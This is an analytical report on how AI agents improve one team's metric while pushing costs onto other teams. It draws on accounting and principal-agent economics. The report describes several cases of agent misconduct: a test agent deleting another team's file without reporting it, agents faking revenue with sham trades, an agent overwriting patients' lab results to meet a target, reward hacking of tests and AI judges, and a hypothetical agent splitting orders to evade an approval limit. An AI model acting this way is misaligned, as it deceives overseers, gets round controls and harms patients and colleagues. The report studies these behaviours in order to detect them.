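# Detecting harms from AI agents that appear in another team's metrics

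## What it means for an agent's cost to appear in another team's numbers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle office work. Usually one team runs the agent and tracks a number, such as requests closed or code merged, to see whether it is helping. That number can improve while the agent causes problems elsewhere. For example, a telephone team may take more calls, an engineer may spend the night on a repair, or someone outside the company may file a legal claim. The team running the agent may not know about these problems, and the people affected may not know that an agent caused them.

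### How an agent's goal becomes a number

Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted a more precise definition because they had to decide which products to list in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They required a system to do most of a task alone, make at least three tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search or a database update) without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and adapt to new tasks.

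Write access matters most here because it lets an agent do harm directly, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only when somebody follows it. The requirement to adapt to new tasks matters less. It led Staufer and colleagues to leave out products built for a single job, such as pure coding tools. A company tracking harm across teams has no reason to exclude them, since an agent that only writes code can still create work for another team.

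Many companies have reason to worry. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. That figure includes companies that were only experimenting, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

The deploying team runs the agent and is responsible for the metric the agent improves. It starts by telling the agent what it wants, sometimes in very plain terms. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, an agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It was told to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the company added a second agent as chief executive. The second agent set targets, such as selling 100 items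 in a week, and sent the shopkeeper messages about its progress. One message congratulated the shopkeeper on $408.75 of revenue, 208% of target.

Developers can do the same thing more formally. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide to its agent software, asks them to write a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. A separate grader checks the work against each criterion and returns the failures, and the agent tries again, by default up to three times. The guide recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". This is sound advice on grading, but the grader examines only the finished file, so even with a careful rubric it can't detect harm that arises in another department the next month.

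The team that deploys an agent tracks it on a dashboard and judges it by the agent's own metric. For example, Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent named Fin, charges $0.99 for each "resolution" and publishes its rules for counting them. A resolution counts if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution", and it includes customers who leave in frustration.

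Intercom partly guards against this. By default, Fin passes the conversation to a person when it detects frustration, and Intercom does not bill for that. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom takes the resolution off the bill. *Fin AI Agent reporting*, by Sher, describes a dashboard for Intercom's customers that reports confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, so a manager can see how much of the total rests on customers' silence. Still, the three figures at the top are the resolution rate, the deflection rate (roughly, the share of conversations that never reach a human) and a customer experience score. A customer who goes silent may have got what they needed, given up or telephoned instead. A telephone call is not a return to the same conversation, so the resolution still counts and the call goes into another team's queue.

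Coding agents come with similar dashboards. Anthropic's dashboard for its coding agent, Claude Code, counts merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that have been accepted) that contain at least one line from the agent. It also ranks the top ten contributors and counts the lines of code that users have accepted, a figure that "does not track subsequent deletions". GitHub's *New Copilot usage metrics impact dashboard* (2026) lists pull requests merged per user per month, merge speed, and lines of code per day. These metrics count real events, and Anthropic suggests reading its own alongside other engineering measures. But they omit the time a colleague spent reviewing the change and the failure that a different engineer repairs three weeks later.

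### Responsibility centres and other ledgers

Those hours would sit in a separate record mostly because firms divide their accounts by who answers for what. The standard unit is the responsibility centre, a part of the firm whose manager answers for a defined set of results and has the authority to affect them. OpenStax's *Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers*, a chapter of an accounting textbook, sets out the main types. The manager of a cost centre, such as a cleaning department, answers only for costs. The manager of a revenue centre, such as an airline's reservations group, answers only for revenue, and the manager of a profit centre, such as a single coffee shop, answers for both. An investment centre adds the capital that the unit uses. This arrangement is based on the controllability principle, the rule that a firm should judge managers only on what they can influence.

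An invented example in the textbook shows what this does to an effect that crosses from one centre to another. During an unusually snowy December, the cleaning department at Apparel World, a department store, runs $980 (5.2%) over budget on overtime, salt, mops and warning signs. In the same month, the children's clothing department beats its profit target by $3,891 (13.5%). Management concludes that the cleaners contributed to that success, because customers could get in easily and safely.

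This is a spillover, an effect of one team's actions on another team's results, and in this case it was beneficial. The connection does not appear in the two reports, which show an overspend for one team and a profit above target for the other. Management found it by looking into the overspend and listening to customers, who had complimented the store on its entrances. Even then, OpenStax does not estimate how much the cleaners contributed to the profit. An agent can cause a harmful spillover that is hidden in the same way, with a good month in the deploying team's report, an overspend in another team's, and nothing in either to connect them. However, the cleaners' overspend was worthwhile, and a cost that an agent causes in another team may also be worthwhile for the firm as a whole. Someone has to compare the two reports to find out.

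The head of Apparel World's cleaning department worked extra hours that December but draws a salary, so wages came out exactly on budget and the accounts don't show those hours. Much of the work that agents push onto other people goes unrecorded in the same way. A support specialist or senior engineer on a fixed salary does the extra work, and the budget looks fine for months while the queue gets longer.

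Financial accounts are not enough, so this report uses "ledger" to mean any record in which a team counts its costs or workload, such as a budget, a call queue, an incident log, a file of complaints or a list of legal claims. OpenStax's *Describe the Effects of Various Decisions on Performance Evaluation of Responsibility Centers* similarly tells managers to use nonfinancial as well as financial information. The receiving team is the team in whose ledger the cost appears. It may belong to the same organisation as the deploying team or to a different one.

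### Three kinds of cost

In the simplest case, the agent does part of a job, the dashboard counts the job as done, and a person does the rest. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a complaint on Intercom's user forum, a customer firm objected that conversations were marked "resolved by Fin" even though its own staff had replied to the customer after Fin. Under Intercom's rules, a conversation stays resolved when a member of staff joins it, as long as the customer has had an answer and has not asked for more help. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and some of those replies may have been only a courtesy.

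An agent can also create work that would not otherwise exist. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company that tests agents on ordinary office and engineering jobs. The tester asked an agent to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of ready-made software components. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Nobody lost work in the test, but in a real firm the other team would find its file missing and have to rebuild it without knowing why it was gone.

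Finally, agents can harm people outside the firm. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

Each kind calls for a different search. Unfinished work existed before the agent arrived, so the firm may still come out ahead if the agent finishes most of it. This work shows up as the same customer or task appearing twice. New work has no earlier version to compare with, and it looks like an ordinary accident or a team that has become slower for no clear reason. The first record of damage to outsiders may be in a ledger that the firm has no right to open.

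### Two problems that are easier to see

Agents also fail in ways that their owners can see in their own metrics. One is doing badly on the measure the owner set. The first Project Vend shop, for example, lost money. The agent didn't take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and it bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. The steepest drop on Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value came from the cubes. The people who had set the goal were already looking at the result, so nobody had to trace anything.

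In the second phase, discounts fell by about 80% after the chief-executive agent arrived, and the shop gave away half as many items. The discounts alone would have looked like a clear improvement, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic points out that both give up the revenue entirely. Here the cost did move, but only from one line to another in the books of a single shop, and Anthropic found it by reading the other line. If the refunds had been in a finance department's budget, the discount figure might have passed for a success for much longer. Anthropic also mentions that staff had to help the agents out of difficult situations with customers, but doesn't say how many hours this took.

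The other problem is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check without doing the task. Coding agents have done this by writing the expected answers directly into the program or by changing the tests. In one case in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), the tests passed only because the agent had made its own replacement for a missing piece of software that the program needed.

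How often agents cheat varies widely by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the December 2026 results ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A deploying team can catch much of this by checking its own number more carefully. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives agents one set of tests to work with and holds back another. The difference between the two pass rates directly measures the faking. Some agents had memorised the visible tests in a lookup table, which doesn't help them pass the hidden ones. A team can check its own agent in a similar way, by running tests the agent has never had access to or by having somebody read the code.

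That sort of check fails on the build cache. Gray Swan also classifies the deletion as reward hacking, because its definition includes agents that cross a boundary they should have respected. But the agent had not faked the result: the tester wanted free space, and 9,100 MB was now free. A manager could measure the cache again every morning and get the same satisfactory answer, because the number was correct and the missing information was in the other team's records.

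These harms raise two questions. One is why they appear first in another team's metrics and why it can take a long time to trace them to their source (a delay called the detection latency). The other is how anyone can attribute them to the agent when a new product, a staff shortage or a snowy December might explain the same figures just as well.

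## Why improving one team's measure moves costs to others

An agent can usually do more or less of something, such as ending conversations early or skipping checks, and a is the amount it does. The deploying team judges the agent by the team's own measure, m(a), here in dollars. The same action costs other teams c(a), so the firm as a whole gets m(a) − c(a).

An agent that pursues only m raises a until m stops rising. Near that peak, reducing a slightly would barely lower m but would still save the other teams money, because c is still rising. The best value of a for the firm is therefore lower. The agent stops where m′(a) = 0, but the firm does best where m′(a) = c′(a). So the agent goes too far whenever c rises with a and is absent from m, even if nobody knows that c exists.

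"Too far" means past the point that is best for the firm, though the firm may still be better off with such an agent than without one. An agent that has reached a hard limit, such as closing every request quickly, may be where the firm wants it if m is still rising faster than c there. When an action helps other teams, the agent does too little of it. For example, a cleaning department that cared only about its budget would have left ice at Apparel World's door.

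### An invented support agent

Suppose an AI support agent handles 10,000 requests a week, and the support team gives it a quicker way to close them. This saves $1.50 per request, or $15,000 a week. But the share of customers who then phone the company rises from 10% to 30%, and the 2,000 extra calls cost the phone team $9 each, or $18,000 a week. The firm therefore loses $3,000 a week, although the support team reports a gain of $15,000.

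The quick style can save money overall if the agent uses it only on simpler requests. Suppose it causes no extra calls on the simplest requests and raises the chance of a call by 40 percentage points on the hardest, with the increase growing steadily in between. The average increase is still 20 points. If the agent starts with the simplest requests and closes a share a of all requests quickly, the support team saves 15,000a dollars and the phone team pays an extra 18,000a² dollars.

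| Requests closed quickly | Support team saves | Phone team pays | Firm's weekly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Simplest 42% (approx.) | $6,250 | $3,125 | +$3,125 |
| All | $15,000 | $18,000 | −$3,000 |

A quick close is worth $1.50 and a call costs $9, so the firm should use quick closes only where they raise the chance of a call by less than one in six. That is about 42% of requests. Beyond that point, the support team gains another $8,750 and the phone team pays another $14,875. The support manager has no reason to stop there, because the team's own figure keeps improving until every request gets a quick close. There are accounting remedies, such as billing the support team for the calls, but someone must first separate those calls from the phone team's ordinary traffic.

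### What economists worked out about people

Managers faced this problem long before software agents existed. Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected cases of organisations that rewarded something other than what they wanted. In one, an insurance company wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers did not, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt. Counting a silent customer's case as resolved creates a similar problem.

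Kerr advised organisations to align rewards with the behaviour they want. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), much of the later accounting literature reduced this to designing pay plans and neglected the other ways companies influence behaviour. This neglect matters for AI agents because they have no pay to adjust.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the problem its standard mathematical form. In the model, a worker divides limited attention between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Rewarding one task makes the worker try harder, but also draws attention away from the others. The paper's leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the tested skills instead. Some teachers cheated, including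 one in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught giving students the answers in 1989.

With one measured task and one that cannot be measured at all, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Like m′(a) − c′(a), the expression subtracts the loss on the task the employer can't measure from the gain on the one it can. If the loss is big enough, the right reward for measured work is zero or negative.

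In one version of the model, the best contract is a flat fee with no incentive pay, even though part of the job can be measured well. Suppose a contractor is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless if the contractor gives those no attention. A bonus for punctuality would make the contractor focus entirely on the deadline. Under a flat fee, the contractor still does some work, because the model assumes that people like working up to a point, and is willing to divide that work as the owner asks.

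Holmstrom and Milgrom found business practices that fit this. When they wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. In their model, franchisees look after the long-term value of the business because they own it, while a hired manager with a strong sales bonus might neglect it.

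Two of their other conclusions are relevant to agents. First, restrictions can replace incentives when an employer cannot measure performance well. For example, a firm could forbid its support agent to use the quick style on billing disputes. Second, employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. This advice works when the tasks are separate, but it could backfire here. The support agent's quick closes create work for the phone team, and dividing the jobs only makes that work a different manager's problem.

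AI agents can have this problem even though they can give each task plenty of attention. The support agent would cause the extra calls even with unlimited time for every customer, because the calls result from how it closes requests.

### How an AI agent differs from a human manager

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared human workers with AI agents. Workers have their own interests, so employers have to give them a reason to cooperate. An AI agent gets its goal from its designer, which in principle makes it easier to manage. But the designer can't write down everything that matters, and the agent may lack the help that people have in filling the gaps.

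"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment", by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, describes a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover would walk around the vase. The mover's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the mover knows that breaking one could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. The paper calls such unwritten obligations implied terms. Most office jobs have an implied term that employees don't shift their work onto another team, such as the phone team.

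The vase example is now dated, because agents built on language models have picked up much common sense from human writing and some of them do avoid the vase. But *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economist's picture of a worker who maximises a fixed goal often fits these agents better than it fits people, since developers train and deploy them to optimise objectives. The experiments below suggest that how well that picture fits depends heavily on the model.

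Speed and scale probably matter more than motive. In a human support team, a shortcut spreads from one person to the next, and some staff refuse to use it. But a new instruction to the agent applies to all 10,000 requests from the first day, so the phone team gets the full 2,000 extra calls in the first week.

An agent can also try more actions than a manager would think of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose goal leaves out some of the things people value, when all of those things compete for limited resources. If the agent keeps optimising until it settles, everything left out falls to its minimum. In the paper's example of a content recommender, the total benefit rises at first and then drops. A short pilot could therefore show a real gain for the firm and miss the later loss.

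Giving an agent more tools also adds to the aspects of quality that an evaluator would have to check. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents and counts these aspects. Each tool adds one, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects and 20 tools give at least 210, so a company that doubles its checking when it doubles the tools checks a much smaller share. The count is pessimistic because it treats every aspect separately, whereas one broad figure such as total cost per customer can reflect many at once, though a single team's dashboard rarely has such a figure.

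Finally, agents lack the informal contact through which people learn that they are causing trouble. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) imagines a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler. Waiting times fall, but people have fewer of the casual conversations that helped them work together. In such conversations, a phone supervisor might also mention to a support manager that calls are up.

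*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two AI agents that don't discuss their conflicting goals. The inventory agent tries to keep products always in stock, while the cash-flow agent tries to limit the money tied up in them. When the inventory agent orders more, the cash-flow agent delays the orders. The inventory agent then marks every order "critical", so the cash-flow agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000. The inventory agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and its profit. Two human managers could have the same conflict, but one would probably talk to the other before resorting to split orders.

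### What agents do when they have a target

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether agents pursue a stated measure even when doing so defeats its purpose. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers saw no misconduct when they told the agents only to maximise net income. They then told the agents running the two coffee roasters that profit was irrelevant and that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 simulated days.

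OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running one coffee roaster, proposed that it and a rival sell each other the same goods at far above the market price so that both could book revenue. When a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the two made such a trade in all three runs. In one run, they swapped 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also accepted the proposal in all three of its runs as the rival. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, on the ground that the revenue would have no economic substance.

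In a variant with a profit target, some of the harm fell on other firms. Two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of raw coffee for $12,000, and each booked the sale as profit. The overpriced kilogram had to stay in stock, because roasting it would have turned the $12,000 into an expense, so one roaster turned away orders from both shops. In real life, the shops would have had empty shelves without knowing why.

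Claude Sonnet 5.5 won the main test honestly, but it earned the most partly by bargaining farmers down to about $4 a kilogram, while the other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this advantage as largely a transfer from the farms. The bargaining wasn't improper, since the farms were separate businesses. But if two departments of one company made the same bargain, it would add nothing to the company's profit.

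In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of jobs, using 40 scenarios in which an agent could hit a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent had to recruit 50 patients a day for a clinical trial and found only 30 eligible. It decided that the laboratory results of another 25 were typing errors and overwrote them. The recruitment figure would have looked fine, but the false results would have harmed the patients and the doctors running the trial.

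Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to nearly 63% for Grok 4.20. The newer model had a lower rate in five of nine families and a higher rate in four, though most of the changes were within sampling error. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own behaviour, most models recognised most of their violations as unethical.

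These figures don't predict how often agents misbehave at work. The scenarios are artificial, other AI models did the scoring, and Li and colleagues themselves call the benchmark a stress test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against pooling rates from different tests. Most of the misbehavior is rule-breaking, but an agent can shift costs without breaking a rule, as the support agent does. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is a better match. It placed language models in simple grid worlds where the score left out a safety goal. Without any training on the task, leading models scored well but did poorly on the hidden goal. Avoiding costs to another department is the same kind of hidden goal when a team's measure leaves those costs out.

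### Telling the agent about other teams' costs

This problem may be easier to fix with an AI agent than with a human manager, whose bonus could suffer from protecting another department. A company can tell the agent to subtract $9 for every expected phone call, without renegotiating a contract. If the agent follows the instruction, m becomes m − c and it stops at 42%. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly propose giving a system information about the wider business, such as advertising revenue and staff retention, as well as its narrow task.

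CoffeeBench offers some support for this. Adding a single sentence that either warned of audits or banned fraud ended the trades at inflated prices. The experimenters had also put pressure on the agents by threatening to replace them. A company that makes no such threat may get better behaviour without doing anything else, much as the flat fee gets better behaviour from the contractor.

After the sentence was added, the agents still pursued revenue by legitimate means such as selling below cost. The sentence ruled out one way of reaching the target but didn't change the target. An instruction to "consider other teams" is likely to be similarly unreliable unless it names the specific harm and the agent can estimate it. To do so, the support agent would need call data that probably belongs to the phone team.

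Instructions also become less effective as tasks get harder. In preliminary tests for *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents meet fewer of their constraints, and compliance fell more for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep revising the goal as they see its effects, which in their model can make the agent useful again. At a company, this requires the phone team to report those effects to whoever revises the goal.

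The agent has no stake in the support team's figures, but the support manager who writes its instructions does, and may well have a bonus that depends on them. I think this is the weakest point in the optimistic case, because Kerr's problem still applies to the manager.

### How selection spreads cost shifting

Cost shifting can also spread when nobody writes a bad instruction. Teams improve agents by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. Suppose the support team tests a few new wordings every week and keeps whichever has the lowest cost per request. Some wordings lower that cost by answering questions better, and others by discouraging customers from replying. The team keeps both kinds because the test doesn't count the extra calls to the phone team. After a few months the agent may be very good at sending people to the phone team, although no person or program chose that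 method.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make a system favour outputs that its evaluator overrates, even if the optimiser doesn't understand the evaluator's mistake. This holds whether developers retrain a model, pick the best of several answers or rewrite its prompt.

An agent's score can rise sharply without its work improving. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an AI judge graded an agent's explanations of the defects it found. An automatic optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of terms the judge scored highly. The paper reports that the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, so a team choosing prompts by pass rate would have kept this one, even though the agent was no better at identifying defects.

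The evidence on selection is mixed, however. *SpecBench* compared ways of searching for better code, including one that always keeps the version with the best score on the visible tests. With OpenAI's Codex agent, this method produced the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores. With another agent, OpenCode, it did better than a more elaborate search. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap for any agent.

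*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that reward hacking fell over successive versions of an agent, as measured on 38 test cases not used for selection. Its method repeatedly rewrote the agent's supporting software and selected the results by a numeric grade. The designers deliberately separated the signal that agents worked towards from the one that decided which agents were kept. A support team could copy this by letting its agent work on cost per request and choosing between versions by the firm's total cost, including phone calls. However, the 38 cases were all problems in writing fast low-level code, and none involved a second team to which costs could move.

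## How responsibility accounting assigns costs and which ones it misses

Suppose a retailer's sales team runs an AI agent that answers enquiries and takes about 1,000 orders a week. The agent promises next-day delivery on 300 of them because customers are more likely to buy when delivery is fast. The warehouse packs those orders in the evening, which adds $12 each in overtime, or $3,600 a week. A payroll clerk codes the overtime by type of cost (wages) and by the responsibility centre where people worked the hours (the warehouse), but there is no code for why the overtime was needed. At the end of the month, the sales manager has good results, and the warehouse manager has to explain an overspend of about $15,600.

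It makes sense to ask the warehouse manager about the overtime bill, because that manager sets the shifts, approves the extra hours and may know a cheaper way to pack. Accountants call this way of booking costs responsibility accounting. *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) describes its basic rule as the controllability principle. The simplest test of control is who authorises the spending, and by that test the overtime belongs to the warehouse.

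### Why firms judge managers on what they control

Fischer (2010), in *The Application of the Controllability Principle and Managers’ Responses*, traces the principle to the American railroads, which were early companies whose staff worked far from head office. In 1885 Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, argued that a manager who answers for results needs "pretty full power over the property" that produces them. Companies later split into divisions and judged managers by results instead of supervising them directly. In 1965 David Solomons recommended that appraisals of a division leave out anything it could not control.

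One argument for the principle is fairness, since managers who lose a bonus over somebody else's mistake may feel cheated, and may stop trying if it keeps happening. The other is risk, because economists usually assume that managers dislike uncertain pay. Suppose a manager would accept a guaranteed $100,000, but wants $105,000 on average if the weather can move the total up or down by $30,000. A firm that ties pay to the weather then pays an extra $5,000 a year and gets nothing for it, because the manager can't change the weather.

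The warehouse manager has a good complaint under this principle, since the warehouse doesn't control what the agent promises. If head office agrees and leaves the overtime out of the warehouse's appraisal, the warehouse manager is treated fairly, but nobody answers for the $3,600 a week, because it was never in the sales manager's report. Fully applied, the principle would charge the overtime to the sales manager, who can change what the agent promises. That is harder than removing it from the warehouse's appraisal, because somebody has to know why the warehouse worked late.

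Fischer cites several studies that found firms rarely follow the controllability principle in practice, partly because nobody in a complicated business can separate controllable factors from uncontrollable ones, and partly because superiors include uncontrollable factors on purpose. Goizueta Business School's *Managers' performance measures and their work behavior* describes a survey of 432 managers by researchers who argue that less controllable measures can have good effects as well as cause stress.

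People also disagree about what a manager controls. In four experiments reported in *Superior-Subordinate Divergence in Controllability Judgments*, Gay, Jackson and colleagues found that superiors and subordinates could reach different judgments about control even when the actual degree of control was the same. An AI agent gives them more to disagree about, because the sales manager can sincerely say that nobody told the agent to promise next-day delivery.

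Organisations can end up worse off after trying to settle how to interpret the controllability principle. *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?* (Chua, Graaf and Kraus, 2026) follows a Swedish municipality's redesign of its performance measurement system, which swung between narrow and broad readings of the principle. The resulting system could not measure performance on complex environmental and social problems. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *What is controllability in municipality governance?*, strict readings can undermine goals that cut across departments, while loose ones frustrate staff who feel accountable for things they can't control.

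### A better test of control

In *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting*, Antle and Demski (1988) argue that a firm should ask whether a figure helps it work out what the manager did, given everything else it already knows, rather than whether the manager has authority over that figure. If x is what the firm already knows, y is the new figure and a is the manager's action, then the manager "conditionally controls" y when the probability of y, given x, still depends on a.

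This test allows an appraisal to include some figures that nobody in the firm can influence. The cleaning department at Apparel World can't control snowfall, but an overspend of $980 suggests the department is well run if snow was heavy and wasteful if December was mild. Once the firm knows the overspend, it should therefore include snowfall in the appraisal.

The test also implies that the warehouse's overtime belongs in the sales manager's appraisal, even though the manager has no authority over warehouse shifts. Two agents could bring in the same sales, one by promising everybody next-day delivery and the other by recommending better products, and the overtime helps the firm tell them apart. I find this test much more useful for AI agents than the authority test, because an agent can affect many figures that its owner has no authority over.

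*The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting: Another Look* (Arya, Glover and Radhakrishnan, 2007) describes two exceptions to the controllability principle. In the first, two people come up with ideas together and then carry them out separately. If the second stage needs strong enough incentives, those incentives also motivate the work in the first, and the firm has no use for a measure of teamwork even though both people conditionally control it. In the second, the employer's own conduct also matters. It can then be best to tie a worker's pay to something the employer controls, as a substitute for a promise the employer can't otherwise make binding.

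*A teaching note on the controllability “Principle” and performance measurement* (Schwartz, Spires and Young, 2017) gives a simpler example, in which a worker prepares parts for final assembly. If the firm can measure the finished product reasonably well, it may gain nothing from grading the preparation, even if the grades cost nothing and contain information available nowhere else. Similarly, a retailer that knew its profit per order after overtime and returns might not need to judge the sales manager on delivery promises. It would still want to count the promises, because a fall in profit per order doesn't show what caused it.

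### Transfer prices

Once a firm decides that the sales team should answer for the overtime, it needs a way to move the cost to that team. Chargeback is the practice of billing a team for shared resources or for costs it causes elsewhere, and companies already use it for AI computing bills. The most direct form is a transfer price, which one part of a firm charges another for goods or services.

The retailer would first define a billable event, such as an order with a next-day promise. It would then set a price per event, here $12, and count the events. Each week it would charge the sales team $3,600 and credit that amount to the warehouse. The transfer itself doesn't change the firm's profit, but profit rises when the sales manager tells the agent to promise next-day delivery only where the promise adds more than $12 in profit. In the notation used earlier, the sales team's measure changes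 from m to m − c.

The price has to be about right, because at $5 the agent would promise too much and at $20 it would turn away worthwhile orders. If the warehouse already has an idle evening shift, the right price could be close to zero.

With perfect transfer prices, each unit's results would reflect all its effects on the others. *Performance Measures and Intra-Firm Spillovers* (Bouwens, Hofmann and van Lent, 2017) gives several reasons why real prices fall short of this. Firms often set transfer prices to reduce tax, and tax law limits which prices they can use. Top management may not know about a spillover, or may be unable to measure it. Transfer prices also work better for goods and services than for problems such as poor information passing between units.

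The main difficulty with an AI agent is not knowing which of its habits create costs for other teams. Suppose a retailer's sales agent describes products too generously, and three weeks later more customers return them. The returns desk has more parcels to open, but it can't bill the sales team because the firm has set no internal charge for generous descriptions. A firm may learn over several years which habits of its human sales staff cause trouble for other departments. An agent can pick up new habits overnight when somebody changes its instructions or the underlying model, which leaves the firm's list of charges out of date.

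An agent can also evade a price. If told to keep next-day charges down, it might write "you should have it tomorrow" in a message without ticking the next-day box, much as the hypothetical inventory agent split its orders to stay under $10,000. Transfer prices therefore work best for stopping a known harm from recurring and do little to help find a new one.

### Cost allocations

A cost allocation divides a shared cost, such as the cost of a returns desk, between teams. The firm chooses a base, which is something it can count for each team, and divides the total cost by the total count to get a rate. It then charges each team that rate times the team's own count.

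Suppose the returns desk costs $20,000 a month and handles 1,000 returns. The retailer also has a telephone sales team that takes as many orders as the agent, but customers return far fewer of the team's orders.

| Team | Orders | Returns | Charge if the base is orders | Charge if the base is returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales team with the agent | 4,000 | 800 | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| Telephone sales team | 4,000 | 200 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

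Both rules recover the full $20,000. But if the agent causes another 100 returns and the desk spends another $2,000 on them, an allocation by orders adds only $1,000 to the charge for the agent's owner. The other $1,000 goes to the telephone team, which had no part in the returns.

Allocating costs by returns has an advantage over a transfer price for generous descriptions, because the firm only needs to know which team sold each returned item and doesn't need to know about the descriptions. The sales team gets a larger bill and has a reason to find out why. But this works only where a firm already allocates the receiving team's costs. Even then, if a customer sues over one of the descriptions, the legal department's costs may be allocated by headcount, which doesn't include AI agents, so the sales team's share wouldn't reflect the harm.

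Economists have long been puzzled that firms allocate fixed costs at all. If the desk's staff are on salaries, one more return adds nothing to the payroll, so charging $20 for it seems to discourage something that is free. *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (Zimmerman, 1979) offers two explanations. One is that an allocation can work like a lump-sum tax, leaving managers with less to spend on perks for themselves. Such a tax doesn't change an agent's behaviour, because subtracting a fixed amount T from m(a) lowers the whole curve by T and leaves its peak at the same a.

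The other explanation is that an allocation can stand in for a cost that is hard to observe. An extra return may add nothing to the payroll, but it makes every other customer wait longer for a refund, and some of them will complain or shop elsewhere. Nobody has a good figure for that harm, but a charge of $20 per return at least makes the sales team treat returns as costly. *Cost Allocation Revisited* (1989) supports the argument with a model of a shared computer system that slows down when busy, where the manager has to buy capacity without knowing how much demand to expect. In the model, cost allocation combined with an anonymous reporting scheme leads the firm to buy the right amount of capacity and share it efficiently.

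The charge is a poor proxy when it doesn't rise and fall with the hidden cost. With a fixed budget of $20,000, the charge is $40 per return in a quiet month with 500 returns and $10 in a busy month with 2,000. Delays are worst in the busy month, when the sales team pays the least for each return that adds to them. If the firm hires more staff as returns grow, the budget rises too, and the charge per return stays closer to the real cost.

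The charge is also misleading when an agent changes the kind of work that arrives. Suppose an ordinary return takes ten minutes, but a customer who was promised a feature the product lacks argues for an hour. The allocation charges the same amount for both. An agent that halved the number of returns but turned most of the rest into hour-long arguments would get a lower bill and leave the desk with more work.

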